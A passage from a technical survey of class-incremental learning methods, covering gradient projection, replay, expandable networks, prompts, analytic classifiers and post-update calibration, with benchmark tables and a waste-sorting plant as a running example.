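If the old inputs lie mostly along (1, 0), projection changes a new gradient of (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would change the output for an old input of (3, 0) by −0.18, while the projected step doesn't change it. For an old input of (3, 0.2), which lies slightly outside the stored direction, the projected step still changes the output by −0.016. A higher threshold reduces these changes but leaves fewer directions for new learning. The projection also acts from the first step of an update, when the EWC penalty is still zero.

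On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with task labels, GPM reached 72.5% accuracy with practically no forgetting, compared with 68.8% for EWC and 79.6% for joint training. Without task labels, it also beat EWC on permuted MNIST, 93.9% to 90.0%. However, after five unrelated image collections, GPM had already blocked 78% of the gradient space, and once no free directions are left, the network can't learn anything more. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) relaxes the rule by allowing steps along old directions, scaled according to how important each direction is.

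### With and without a task label

Van de Ven and colleagues tested EWC and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) in all three incremental settings, along with synaptic intelligence, a penalty method that estimates importance during training. The table also shows plain replay with 100 stored images per class. All figures are final accuracies in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
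|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

With task labels, the three protective methods come close to joint training on MNIST, and LwF also does so on CIFAR-100. Splitting the same number of weights into a separate small network for each task is a stronger baseline than naive fine-tuning. It gave 99.6% on MNIST and 76.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than EWC on both.

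In the class-incremental setting, where the model gets no task labels, the penalties barely help on the digits. EWC scores 20.6%, and a model that knew only the two digits in the last of the five tasks would score 20%. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since van de Ven and colleagues searched over a range of penalty strengths.

The failure is less complete in some experiments. In Chaudhry and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, EWC clearly beat naive fine-tuning, though plain training with a few stored images did far better.

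#### Why protecting the old answers isn't enough

The battery photograph that scored 3 for battery and 3.5 for metal went into the metal bin although its old logits hadn't changed. Even perfect protection of the old model can't prevent this, because training on only metal and paper does nothing to keep the metal logit below 3 for a battery.

Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that the failure comes mainly from this missing comparison between old and new classes. Replay makes the comparison during training. Template methods such as iCaRL's nearest-mean rule make it when the model classifies an image. Another template method trains a small generative model for each class and stores no images. In the class-incremental setting, it reached 93.8% accuracy on the digits and 46.8% on the photographs, though generative methods in these tests used up to three times as many weights.

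LwF reached 25.6% on the photographs, so constraining outputs can help without a label. This may be because the new photographs resemble the old ones more than new digits resemble old digits. The CIFAR-100 network also had frozen convolutional layers, pretrained on similar images, so its basic features couldn't change.

### What the methods can still contribute

Stored images let the network compare old classes with new ones, and adding a constraint can then improve accuracy further. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, adding EWC to plain training with stored images raised final accuracy on split MNIST by six points. Distillation likewise helped iCaRL, except when classes arrived only two at a time. Saha and colleagues found that a replay method beat GPM in class-incremental learning, and proposed combining GPM with a small amount of replay.

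Newer replay methods still use distillation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, give every class a target direction for its features and keep the angles between all the targets equal. For K classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1), so it changes from −1/3 with four materials to −1/5 with six. The targets for glass and batteries therefore have to move a little when new materials arrive. A distillation loss limits how far the features of each training image move from the old model's:

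L_distill = ½ (cos(old features, new features) − 1)²

With 200 or 500 stored images in total, the method outperformed all the replay methods it was compared with, in both the class-incremental and task-incremental settings. This is evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

Constraints on the update can also be combined with pretrained features. *LW2G* (2024) applies gradient projection to prompts, which are small sets of learned inputs that adapt a pretrained network to new tasks.

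#### Stronger gradient projection

Peng and colleagues achieved some of the best recent results without exemplars, and their explanation of forgetting also reveals a gap in GPM. New gradients line up with the sharp directions of the old loss partly because of the inputs to each layer and partly because of the error signals passed back through it, but GPM deals only with the inputs. Their addition, backGP, also removes the part of each gradient that lies along the error signals of old tasks.

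They tested it on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five classes, with a modern image network called ConvNeXt.

| Version | Final accuracy | Backward transfer (average change on old tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPM | 70.0% | −18.1 points |
| GPM with spectral regularisation | 77.6% | −14.9 points |
| GPM with spectral regularisation and backGP | 89.8% | −0.4 points |

Spectral regularisation is a penalty that keeps each layer from transmitting signals strongly in only a few directions. It helped the network learn new tasks. Adding backGP then removed nearly all the forgetting, but lowered accuracy on tasks just after they were learned by about two points. With the same additions, the scaled version of gradient projection reached 91.4%.

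These figures almost certainly come from tests in which the network was given a task label. The original GPM experiments, whose results Peng and colleagues reprint, provided one, and backGP's accuracy is higher with 20 tasks of five classes than with ten tasks of ten. That makes sense if the network only has to choose among the classes within a task, but would be surprising if it had to choose among all hundred. The gain over GPM is impressive, but it doesn't show that backGP would keep batteries out of the metal bin without a task label.

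### When to choose them

EWC and GPM both need the old training images again after training on the old task, EWC to compute its importance scores and GPM to compute its stored directions. A plant that bought its model without the data, or has deleted the photographs, can't normally use either method. It can still use LwF, which needs only the old model and new images. It may also be able to use EWC if the supplier saved the state of its optimiser. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher information with the running average of squared gradients that some optimisers already keep, and this worked slightly better in task-incremental tests.

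These methods are worth considering if the task is always known when the model is used, for instance because each production line handles its own products. LwF is the first choice when old and new images look alike. Gradient projection suits a large network that will learn a limited number of tasks and must lose as little accuracy as possible on the old ones. The developer should compare either method with separate small networks.

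If the task is unknown, none of the three is a safe choice on its own. An operator who is allowed to keep images should start with replay and add a constraint only if it improves accuracy on the old classes that matter. If keeping images is not allowed, the operator should first consider class templates or a frozen pretrained extractor. Importance scores and stored directions also come from the old data, so a hospital that needs a formal privacy guarantee has to account for them. The sorting plant has no task labels and no obligation to delete its photographs, so it should keep the battery pictures and replay them.

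## Starting from a pretrained network or adding new parts

Penalties and projections limit how much an update changes the weights that old classes depend on. A developer can instead keep those weights fixed, either by giving each task its own new weights or by starting from a pretrained network whose features are good enough to use unchanged.

### A new feature extractor for every task

DER (Dynamically Expandable Representation, unrelated to Dark Experience Replay) freezes the old feature extractor and trains a new one beside it. Zhou and colleagues write the logits after the second task as

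z = W · [φ_old(x), φ_new(x)]

The brackets join the two feature vectors end to end, so the head W receives twice as many features as before. In one illustration, an extractor trained on cars extracts features for wheels and windows, and a later one trained on cats extracts features for fur markings. The first extractor is frozen, so training the second can't overwrite it. DER still needs exemplars because every update creates a new head that must be trained on all the classes, old and new.

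Adding extractors makes the network larger. FOSTER limits this growth by adding one extractor, training the enlarged network, and then distilling it into a single network of the original size. The FOSTER paper argues that separate extractors learn many of the same features. For example, if the old classes include tigers and the new ones zebras, both extractors will learn to detect stripes. MEMO copies only the deep layers, because the shallow layers of different extractors are similar.

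Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100. The sizes are in millions of weights, and the accuracies are final.

| Method | Size, 10 tasks | Accuracy, 10 tasks | Size, 20 tasks | Accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.46 | 41.0% | 0.46 | 38.7% |
| FOSTER | 0.46 | 53.2% | 0.46 | 49.4% |
| MEMO | 3.62 | 58.5% | 7.14 | 54.2% |
| DER | 4.60 | 58.6% | 9.27 | 54.0% |
| Learning to Prompt (pretrained) | 85.7 | 83.4% | 85.7 | 79.0% |

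After 20 tasks, DER's extra weights take up 35 megabytes, as much as about 11,500 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images, or nearly a quarter of the training set. FOSTER avoids this extra storage, but its final accuracy is about five points lower. MEMO matches DER's accuracy with roughly a fifth fewer weights, though both FOSTER and MEMO did badly in Cha and Cho's tests. A sorting plant could spare the disk space but might have more trouble with speed, because DER has to run all its extractors for every object on the belt.

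### Prompts and adapters

The last row of the table is a different kind of method. Learning to Prompt (L2P) starts from a pretrained vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information over many layers. L2P freezes this network and trains a pool of prompts, which are short sequences of extra tokens:

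1. The frozen network computes the features of the image.
2. L2P compares these features with a learned key for each prompt and selects the prompts whose keys are most similar.
3. It places the selected prompts in front of the image's own tokens, and the frozen network processes them all together.
4. Training changes the prompts, the keys and the classifier head.

CODA-Prompt uses learned weights to blend the prompts, whereas L2P picks a few of them. EASE trains an adapter, a small set of extra layers, for each task and combines the resulting features.

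L2P scored about 25 points higher than DER, but this is weak evidence for the value of prompts, because L2P started with a network that was already trained on a large image collection and was almost 200 times the size of the single extractor used by the other methods. Zhou and colleagues point out that prompts often fail without such a network. They also object that some prompt methods select prompts for a whole batch of test images at once, which gives the model information about the other images that a camera judging one object at a time wouldn't have.

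Freezing the main network doesn't stop forgetting, since later tasks can still change the prompts and the head. In *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested methods on CIFAR-100 split into 10 tasks and into 50. Going from 10 to 50 tasks lowered L2P's final accuracy from 79.2% to 61.8%, and CODA-Prompt's from 86.4% to 55.7%. The accuracy of EASE, which keeps its adapters separate, fell less, from 87.7% to 74.5%, but EASE takes longer to classify an image as the number of tasks grows.

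### Leaving the features alone

SimpleCIL applies iCaRL's nearest-mean rule to frozen features, without any training. It picks the class whose average feature vector has the smallest angle to the image's feature vector. Because the features don't change, the averages stay accurate and the method needs no exemplars. Zhou and colleagues report that a classifier of this kind easily beats L2P and its successor DualPrompt, which suggests that much of those methods' accuracy came from the pretrained network.

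Comparing angles works poorly when the class averages resemble each other. All the plant's photographs show the same belt under the same lamps, so all their feature vectors have a large part in common. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, found strong correlations between class averages on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ordinary classes as paintings, cartoons, toys and so on. They corrected for this with the score

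sₖ = φ(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ cₖ

where cₖ is the sum of the feature vectors of class k, and G is the sum of φφᵀ over the images of all classes. Multiplying by G⁻¹ plays down the directions that are strong in every image. It raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

RanPAC also inserts a random layer between the features and the classifier. The layer multiplies the features by a random matrix, producing more outputs than inputs, and applies a nonlinear function. Suppose a shiny surface suggests metal, print suggests paper, and shiny print suggests a battery. A linear score can only add the separate evidence from shine and print. A unit that computes max(0, shine + print − 1), with both features between 0 and 1, responds only to the combination. A large random layer contains many such combinations, and some will be useful. The layer stays fixed, so it needs no protection from forgetting, although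 a trained layer might separate the classes better.

McDonnell and colleagues used the same pretrained network as earlier methods, stored no images, and reported final error rates 20% to 62% lower on seven benchmarks.

#### Why the order of tasks doesn't matter

Analytic learning computes the classifier head with a formula, where most other methods use gradient descent. The usual formula is ridge regression. Let each row of Φ hold the features of one image, and let the matching row of Y hold a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Ridge regression chooses the head W that minimises

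‖Y − ΦW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−2Φᵀ(Y − ΦW) + 2λW = 0

W = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ ΦᵀY

Both products are sums over images, so they are also sums over tasks:

ΦᵀΦ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ = G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T

ΦᵀY = Σᵢ φᵢyᵢᵀ = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T

For every update, the developer computes G and C from the new images, adds them to the running totals, and can then delete the images. A new class adds a column to C. The old images have the label 0 for that class, so they would add nothing to the column. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, W is exactly the head that ridge regression would find with all the images at once.

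Take two features, λ = 1, and two tasks with a single photograph each. The battery has features (3, 0), and the tin can has (1, 1). With matrices written row by row, the totals are

G₁ = [(9, 0), (0, 0)], C₁ = (3, 0) for battery

G₂ = [(1, 1), (1, 1)], C₂ = (1, 1) for metal

G₁ + G₂ + I = [(11, 1), (1, 2)]

and the inverse of the last matrix is 1/21 × [(2, −1), (−1, 11)]. Multiplying it by C₁ and C₂ gives weights of (0.286, −0.143) for battery and (0.048, 0.476) for metal. Learning metal first would give the same numbers, because G₂ + G₁ is the same matrix. The table compares these scores with those of two outputs that each learned from their own task alone.

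| Photograph | Battery score, combined | Metal score, combined | Battery score, separate | Metal score, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Tin can | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The separate outputs would send the battery to the metal bin. The combined solution doesn't, even though no training round contained both photographs. G₁ still records the battery's features, and the metal column of C has a zero for the battery, so the solution keeps the metal output low for it. Weight penalties don't provide this comparison between old and new classes.

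ACIL, an early analytic method, reaches the same result without inverting the whole matrix again at each update. It stores R = (G + λI)⁻¹, updates it with the new features, and then corrects the old weights:

W_old ← W_old − R G_new W_old

In the example, the battery weights after the first task are (0.3, 0), and the correction changes them to (0.286, −0.143), as before.

The measurements agree with the algebra. On CIFAR-100, ACIL ended at 86.7% with 10 tasks and 86.8% with 20 or 50.

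This exactness holds only for a fixed feature extractor. If a developer adapts the network to the first task, as many users of RanPAC do, the result depends on which classes came first. The matrix G also grows with the square of the number of features. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with random layers 8,192 or 16,384 units wide, and at the larger size G alone takes about a gigabyte. The totals aren't anonymous either, because if a class has only one scan, its column of C is that scan's feature vector.

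### When the exact solution is still a poor one

New classes can be confused with old ones if the method doesn't share the matrix G between them. CIFNet (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate statistics for each class and leaves the old outputs untouched. Its new outputs therefore start with no evidence about the old classes, like the separate metal output in the example. CIFNet supplies that evidence from a small store of old feature vectors, which also affects how far its confidence can be trusted. On CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task, its final accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 67.1% for ACIL. ACIL shares G but also has a random layer, so sharing G may account for only part of the gap.

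If the frozen features do not suit the new classes at all, a class-average method fails and continuing to train the extractor could be the better choice, according to Zhou and colleagues. The evidence that further training helps is mixed. In tests by Dopico-Castro and colleagues, TagFex, which keeps training a pretrained extractor, scored 69.3% on CIFAR-100, beating ACIL but using about 19 times as much energy as CIFNet. On CORe50, a collection of video frames of 50 objects, TagFex ended at 52.5% and ACIL at 83.7%.

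### Comparisons with the same pretrained network

Jiang and colleagues used the same vision transformer, pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet-21K, for every method they tested. Their method, MIN, combines an analytic classifier with learned noise that masks features irrelevant to the task. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to misclassify. The figures are final accuracies.

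| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 79.2% | 61.8% | 43.1% |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.4% | 55.7% | 40.4% |
| EASE | 87.7% | 74.5% | 45.4% |
| ACIL | 86.7% | 86.8% | 53.3% |
| RanPAC | 89.6% | 87.2% | 54.1% |
| MIN | 92.1% | 89.8% | 64.3% |

Several methods perform similarly on CIFAR-100 when it is split into ten tasks. With fifty tasks, a clear gap appears between methods that accumulate statistics and those that keep training. Results on ImageNet-A show that even the best methods depend on how well the pretrained features fit the data.

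Other recent work starts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a battery". Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, leave CLIP frozen and describe each class by the mean and covariance of its image features. A covariance matrix for CLIP's 512 features has over 131,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from the images of one class, so they mix it with the average over all classes:

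Σₖ = (1 − α) Σ_shared + α Σ_class + λI

TAP then combines the resulting probabilities with those from the text comparison. On ImageNet-R, estimating each class's covariance alone gave a final accuracy of 71.2%. Mixing in the shared covariance, a decades-old statistical technique, raised it to 81.3%. Adding the text comparison raised it to 82.9%, and adjusting the wording for each class added less than 0.2 points.

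Wang and colleagues tested TAP on nine data sets, each split into ten tasks. The table shows final accuracies for five of these data sets. FeCAM also uses covariances, and BOFA adapts CLIP to each task.

| Method | Food-101 | CIFAR-100 | Cars | ObjectNet | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 85.5% | 71.4% | 78.5% | 26.4% | 18.5% |
| SimpleCIL | 85.5% | 76.6% | 87.4% | 40.1% | 47.9% |
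| FeCAM | 88.6% | 82.0% | 87.3% | 39.2% | 57.2% |
| BOFA | 86.6% | 79.5% | 90.8% | 47.2% | 60.8% |
| TAP | 89.7% | 84.2% | 91.3% | 49.2% | 64.6% |

TAP came first on all nine. It also trained quickly, taking 161 seconds for all ten ImageNet-R tasks, compared with 1,729 for BOFA. MEMO, which also ran on CLIP and stored 20 images per class, came within 1.2 points of TAP on Aircraft. That gap is too small to show which is better, because all the results come from a single class order.

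These results also come from the developers' own runs. On ImageNet-R, TAP's reported settings scored higher than all four neighbouring settings in the paper, so they may have been tuned on the benchmark. But the neighbouring settings scored less than a quarter of a point lower, so tuning is unlikely to explain TAP's whole lead.

A second, independent test of order-independence put half the classes in the first task. On eight of the nine data sets, SimpleCIL's final accuracy was the same to two decimal places as with ten equal tasks.

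### Do these methods work outside vision?

Biologists keep discovering enzymes with new functions, so a program that predicts enzyme function has to keep learning new classes. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (Gao, 2026) tests nine class-incremental methods on this task with five frozen protein encoders. These include ESM2-650M, which processes the amino acid sequence as a language model processes text, and GearNet-Edge, which uses the protein's three-dimensional structure. The table shows final average accuracy on two data sets, with 348 and 4,788 classes.

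| Method | ESM2, 348 classes | GearNet, 348 classes | ESM2, 4,788 classes | GearNet, 4,788 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 73.9% | 52.1% | 99.5% | 68.4% |
| Replay | 57.2% | 34.5% | 58.2% | 25.7% |
| EASE | 55.4% | 29.4% | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| FeCAM | 75.0% | 43.4% | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| RanPAC | 74.3% | 21.8% | 82.2% | 26.1% |

RanPAC matches joint training with one encoder but does worse than plain replay with another. Regrouping the classes into different tasks made much less difference than changing the encoder.

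RanPAC's poor result with GearNet is more likely due to a mismatch between its settings and GearNet's features than to the features themselves. Joint training on those features gets 52.1% on the smaller data set, and even a simple classifier with one covariance matrix for all classes got 47.2%. Gao used the same hyperparameters throughout, although the ratio between the largest and smallest variance within classes differed between encoders by about five orders of magnitude. A λ that stabilizes the matrix inverse for one encoder can be far too small or too large for another. Tuning RanPAC separately for each encoder might therefore fix the problem, but Gao deliberately didn't try this because the aim was to see whether the methods work unchanged.

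Gao's results also show that a classifier can match its jointly trained version and still perform badly. Ridge regression guarantees the same head whatever the order of tasks, but with 4,788 classes and ESM2 features compressed to 256 dimensions, it got 34.0%. A small neural network jointly trained on the full features got 99.5%. On the smaller data set, SimpleCIL's rule got 16.7%, against 61.0% for the shared-covariance method.

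RanPAC also had a forgetting score of 6.8 points with ESM2 on the smaller data set, although its accuracy didn't vary between three random task orders. The drop in accuracy probably came only from the growing number of classes to choose from.

The best covariance depended on the amount of data. A single shared matrix worked best for all five encoders with 348 classes, while separate matrices worked best for four of the five with 4,788 classes. These results support mixing the two, as TAP does, but choosing the proportion for each data set. All of this evidence comes from enzymes, and other proteins may behave differently.

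### Were the new classes really new?

ImageNet-21K has about 21,000 categories, which cover most of the everyday things in CIFAR-100. A network pretrained on it has probably learned what an apple looks like before the task that introduces apples. A high score on CIFAR-100 then shows that the pretraining was broad, but is little evidence of how the method would handle classes missing from the pretraining data.

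The CLIP results partly support this objection. On Food-101, CLIP gets 85.5% using only the names of the dishes, and SimpleCIL gets the same score using all the training photographs, so there was little left to learn from that data set.

Overlap with the pretraining data is a good reason to use a pretrained network. A plant that wants to detect batteries benefits from a network already trained on thousands of examples of them, and has no reason to start from scratch for the sake of a purer experiment. But this advantage doesn't help a developer predict what will happen when a manufacturer brings out a battery unlike anything in the pretraining data.

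Dopico-Castro and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by using extractors pretrained without labels, so that ImageNet labels couldn't leak into their test on ImageNet-100. ACIL still reached 88.5% on that test. But ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet, so pretraining on the full collection still exposes an extractor to the same images, even without labels. ACIL reached 67.1% on CIFAR-100 with the same type of extractor. CIFAR-100 images are much smaller and blurrier, which may explain part of the difference.

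Tests on unusual images are only a partial answer, because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A change how things look but still show ordinary ImageNet classes. Aircraft is a better test, because the model has to tell similar types of aeroplane apart and CLIP alone gets only 18.5%. Much of TAP's 64.6% must therefore come from the new training images. TAP scores lower on only one of the nine data sets, ObjectNet. The enzymes are furthest from ordinary photographs, though the encoders had probably been trained on many of the same proteins without their functions.

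Before an update, a developer can measure the overlap by testing the unmodified network on labelled photographs of the new class, either using CLIP with the class name or using class averages computed from a handful of images. If the network already recognises 85% of the photographs, an update that reaches 88% has added three percentage points. The photographs should come from the plant's own belt, because the pretraining data may include clean batteries from shop catalogues but no crushed ones covered in coffee grounds.

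## Checking confidence and the handling of unknown inputs

A sorting plant can have a worker check any object for which the camera's highest probability is below, say, 80%. This rule works only if the camera is right about as often as its probabilities suggest, but updates tend to make it overconfident. The rule can also fail for materials the camera was not trained on, because softmax always divides 100% among the known materials.

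### How far a probability can be trusted

A model's confidence in a prediction is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If the model makes 100 predictions at 0.90 confidence and 70 of them are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.20.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. It sorts N test predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and weights each bin b by its number of predictions n_b:

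ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

If the camera made another 100 predictions at 0.60 confidence and got 55 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for those predictions would be 0.05, and the ECE would be (0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125, or 12.5%. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, since a camera that is right 15% of the time and always reports 15% confidence has an ECE of zero.

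The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T after training:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For the photograph of the battery that went into the metal bin, T = 2 lowers the probability of metal from 58% to 45% and leaves battery at 35%. The prediction is still metal, but a worker is more likely to see the object.

The developer chooses the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on labelled validation images, which the network didn't train on. After an update, the plant has plenty of these images for the new materials but usually none for the old ones. A temperature fitted to the new materials alone is too low, because the camera makes fewer mistakes on them.

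Like BiC's correction, the temperature T has to be fitted on held-out data rather than on exemplars used for training. The network classifies nearly all of those exemplars correctly, and when every prediction is correct, cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero. Fitting T to them therefore makes an overconfident model even more confident.

### Validation images for the old classes

*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) proposed Replayed Calibration, a method that keeps some validation images from every task. After each update, it fits the temperature to the stored images together with the new task's validation images. It also works with vector scaling, which gives each logit its own multiplier and offset and can therefore change the predicted class.

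They tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100, satellite photographs of land use (EuroSAT) and frames from Atari games. The table shows final accuracy and ECE, in per cent, for two of these.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | EuroSAT accuracy | EuroSAT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.4 | 14.6 | 91.5 | 4.5 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 7.9 | 72.4 | 19.8 | 76.6 |
| Replay | 40.4 | 38.4 | 80.6 | 11.1 |
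| Replay, temperature from new task | 23.2 | 23.7 | 78.0 | 13.0 |
| Replay, temperature with Replayed Calibration | 15.3 | 14.6 | 81.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay, vector scaling with Replayed Calibration | 46.8 | 26.0 | 85.0 | 4.7 |

After naive fine-tuning, a model is nearly always wrong about old classes but remains confident. Replay helps, but on CIFAR-100 its expected calibration error (ECE) is well over twice that of joint training.

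Accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3% because Li and colleagues left the temperature in the network when they trained it on the next task, so it affected all later training. The methods that followed apply the temperature only to the finished model, where it can't change any prediction. Li and colleagues also say that Replayed Calibration always improves calibration, but their results include a few exceptions. With one replay method, for example, ECE on the digits rose from 1.25% to 1.43%, though most of the gains are much larger than that rise.

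When storage is limited, keeping images for validation leaves fewer for training. In a test in *T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025), reserving a quarter of the stored CIFAR-100 images for validation lowered average accuracy from 56.3% to 53.6%.

#### Making the exemplars harder

T-CIL avoids this cost by altering the exemplars until the network makes mistakes on them, then fitting the temperature to the altered images. To push an image x towards a wrong class y′, it changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the loss for that class:

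x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y′))

The plant would proceed as follows after an update:

1. Find the best temperature for the validation photographs of the new materials.
2. Push the exemplars of the new materials towards the class whose average features are farthest away, which is the hardest mistake to cause. Adjust ε until these altered exemplars give the same temperature as the validation photographs.
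3. With the same ε, push the exemplars of old materials towards the nearest class, such as batteries towards metal. These cause more errors, much as real photographs of old materials would.
4. Fit one temperature to all the altered exemplars.

Hwang and colleagues combined this with plain replay on three image datasets. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent, averaged over the sequence of tasks.

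| Calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Temperature from new task | 24.0 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| T-CIL | 17.7 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

T-CIL's advantage comes almost entirely from treating old and new exemplars differently. When Hwang and colleagues pushed every exemplar towards its nearest class, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 16.4%, no better than using the new task alone. Pushing every exemplar towards its farthest class gave 14.5%.

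T-CIL therefore assumes rather than measures how much worse the old classes are. The assumption worked well with the expanding network DER, where ECE on CIFAR-100 fell from 22.4% to 4.4%. With Weight Aligning on Tiny ImageNet, ECE rose slightly, from 11.0% to 11.4%. Weight Aligning already shrinks the logits of the new classes, so it had removed much of the overconfidence before T-CIL was applied.

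### Why one temperature can't suit every task

Suppose the camera reports 90% confidence on both batteries and plastic, but correctly classifies 60% of the batteries and 90% of the plastic. In the simplified case where each prediction is a choice between two classes, 90% confidence means the logits differ by 2.2.

| Temperature | Confidence on both | Gap on batteries | Gap on plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
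| 1 | 90% | 30 points | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 5.4 | 60% | 0 | 30 points |

No temperature removes both gaps. But with equal numbers of batteries and plastic objects, a temperature of 2 gives an overall ECE of zero, because the camera is right 75% of the time at 75% confidence. Operators who check only the overall ECE would miss the overconfidence on batteries.

#### A temperature that depends on distance

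Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, found the best temperature for each task from its own validation images. It varied among the old tasks and was lower for the most recent ones. Their method, Distance-Aware Temperature Scaling, estimates how far a class is from the newest task. If μ is the average feature vector of a class, the distance of class c is

d(c) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(μ_c, μ_c′) over all new classes c′

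After rescaling the distances to run from 0 to 1, the method sets the temperature to

T(c) = T_base + w_c · d(c)

The method fits T_base and the weights w_c to stored validation images, as in Replayed Calibration. At test time the true classes are unknown, so it matches each image in a batch to the nearest class average. It keeps the most commonly matched classes, enough to cover 60% of the batch, and uses their average distance to set one temperature for the whole batch.

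The table gives the average of the per-task ECEs and the change in ECE on the newest task compared with no calibration, both in percentage points. BloodCell contains microscope images of eight kinds of blood cell, with the rarer kinds arriving later.

| Method | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 newest | Tiny ImageNet average | Tiny ImageNet newest | BloodCell average | BloodCell newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
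| No calibration | 35.6 | – | 38.1 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Replayed Calibration | 10.0 | +6.4 | 14.5 | +7.2 | 9.9 | +12.5 |
| T-CIL | 9.6 | +7.1 | 10.5 | +16.8 | 10.1 | +13.3 |
| DATS | 7.6 | −1.3 | 11.8 | −2.7 | 9.9 | +0.2 |

Both single-temperature methods increased error on the newest task on every data set. On Tiny ImageNet, T-CIL had the lowest average error but added nearly 17 points of error on the newest classes. The three methods had almost the same average error on the blood cells, so the average alone would not have shown the one clear difference between them. On CIFAR-100, calibration after all ten tasks took 24 seconds in total with Replayed Calibration, 54 with DATS and 511 with T-CIL.

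In this comparison, each test set came from a single task, so DATS could infer the task from the batch as a whole. It wouldn't have this advantage in a sorting plant, where every batch would mix old and new materials. The average distance would hardly change from batch to batch, and DATS would set nearly the same temperature for everything. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that their way of inferring the task may become less reliable when the stream of inputs changes quickly.

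#### Choosing a temperature for each image

*MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) removes the need for batches by sorting individual images into two groups, each with its own temperature. A single-layer network chooses the group from four inputs: the difference between the two highest logits (the margin), the total probability of the old classes, the total probability of the new classes, and the full list of probabilities. The developer trains this network on half of a calibration set made with T-CIL's altered exemplars, then fits the two temperatures to the other half. An extra loss penalises any difference between average confidence and accuracy within a group.

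The margin is useful because forgetting changes how it relates to the gap between confidence and accuracy. After joint training on CIFAR-100, this gap was about the same for small and large margins. After incremental training, the gap grew with the margin, so the predictions that looked safest needed the largest correction.

| Setting | Accuracy | ECE, one temperature (T-CIL) | ECE, two temperatures |
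|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29.4% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet, 20,000 exemplars | 49.5% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 91.0% | 5.2% | 4.6% |

With a jointly trained network, using one temperature or two gave the same ECE of 0.87%, so the second temperature seems to correct something specific to incremental training. Using more than two groups brought no further gain.

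Most of the total improvement still comes from T-CIL's altered exemplars. Without them, the two-temperature method had an ECE of 16.0% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the 16.1% from ordinary temperature scaling on the new task. It also lowered BiC's ECE only slightly, from 27.5% to 26.7%.

Yun and colleagues also gave the calibration step the true task of every image and used a separate temperature for each task. This gave an ECE of 5.9%, hardly better than using one temperature for all tasks. This result doesn't contradict Serra and Buettner's, because an ECE pooled over all tasks lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another. For the same reason, the 4.5% in the table doesn't guarantee that the probabilities for any particular old class are reliable.

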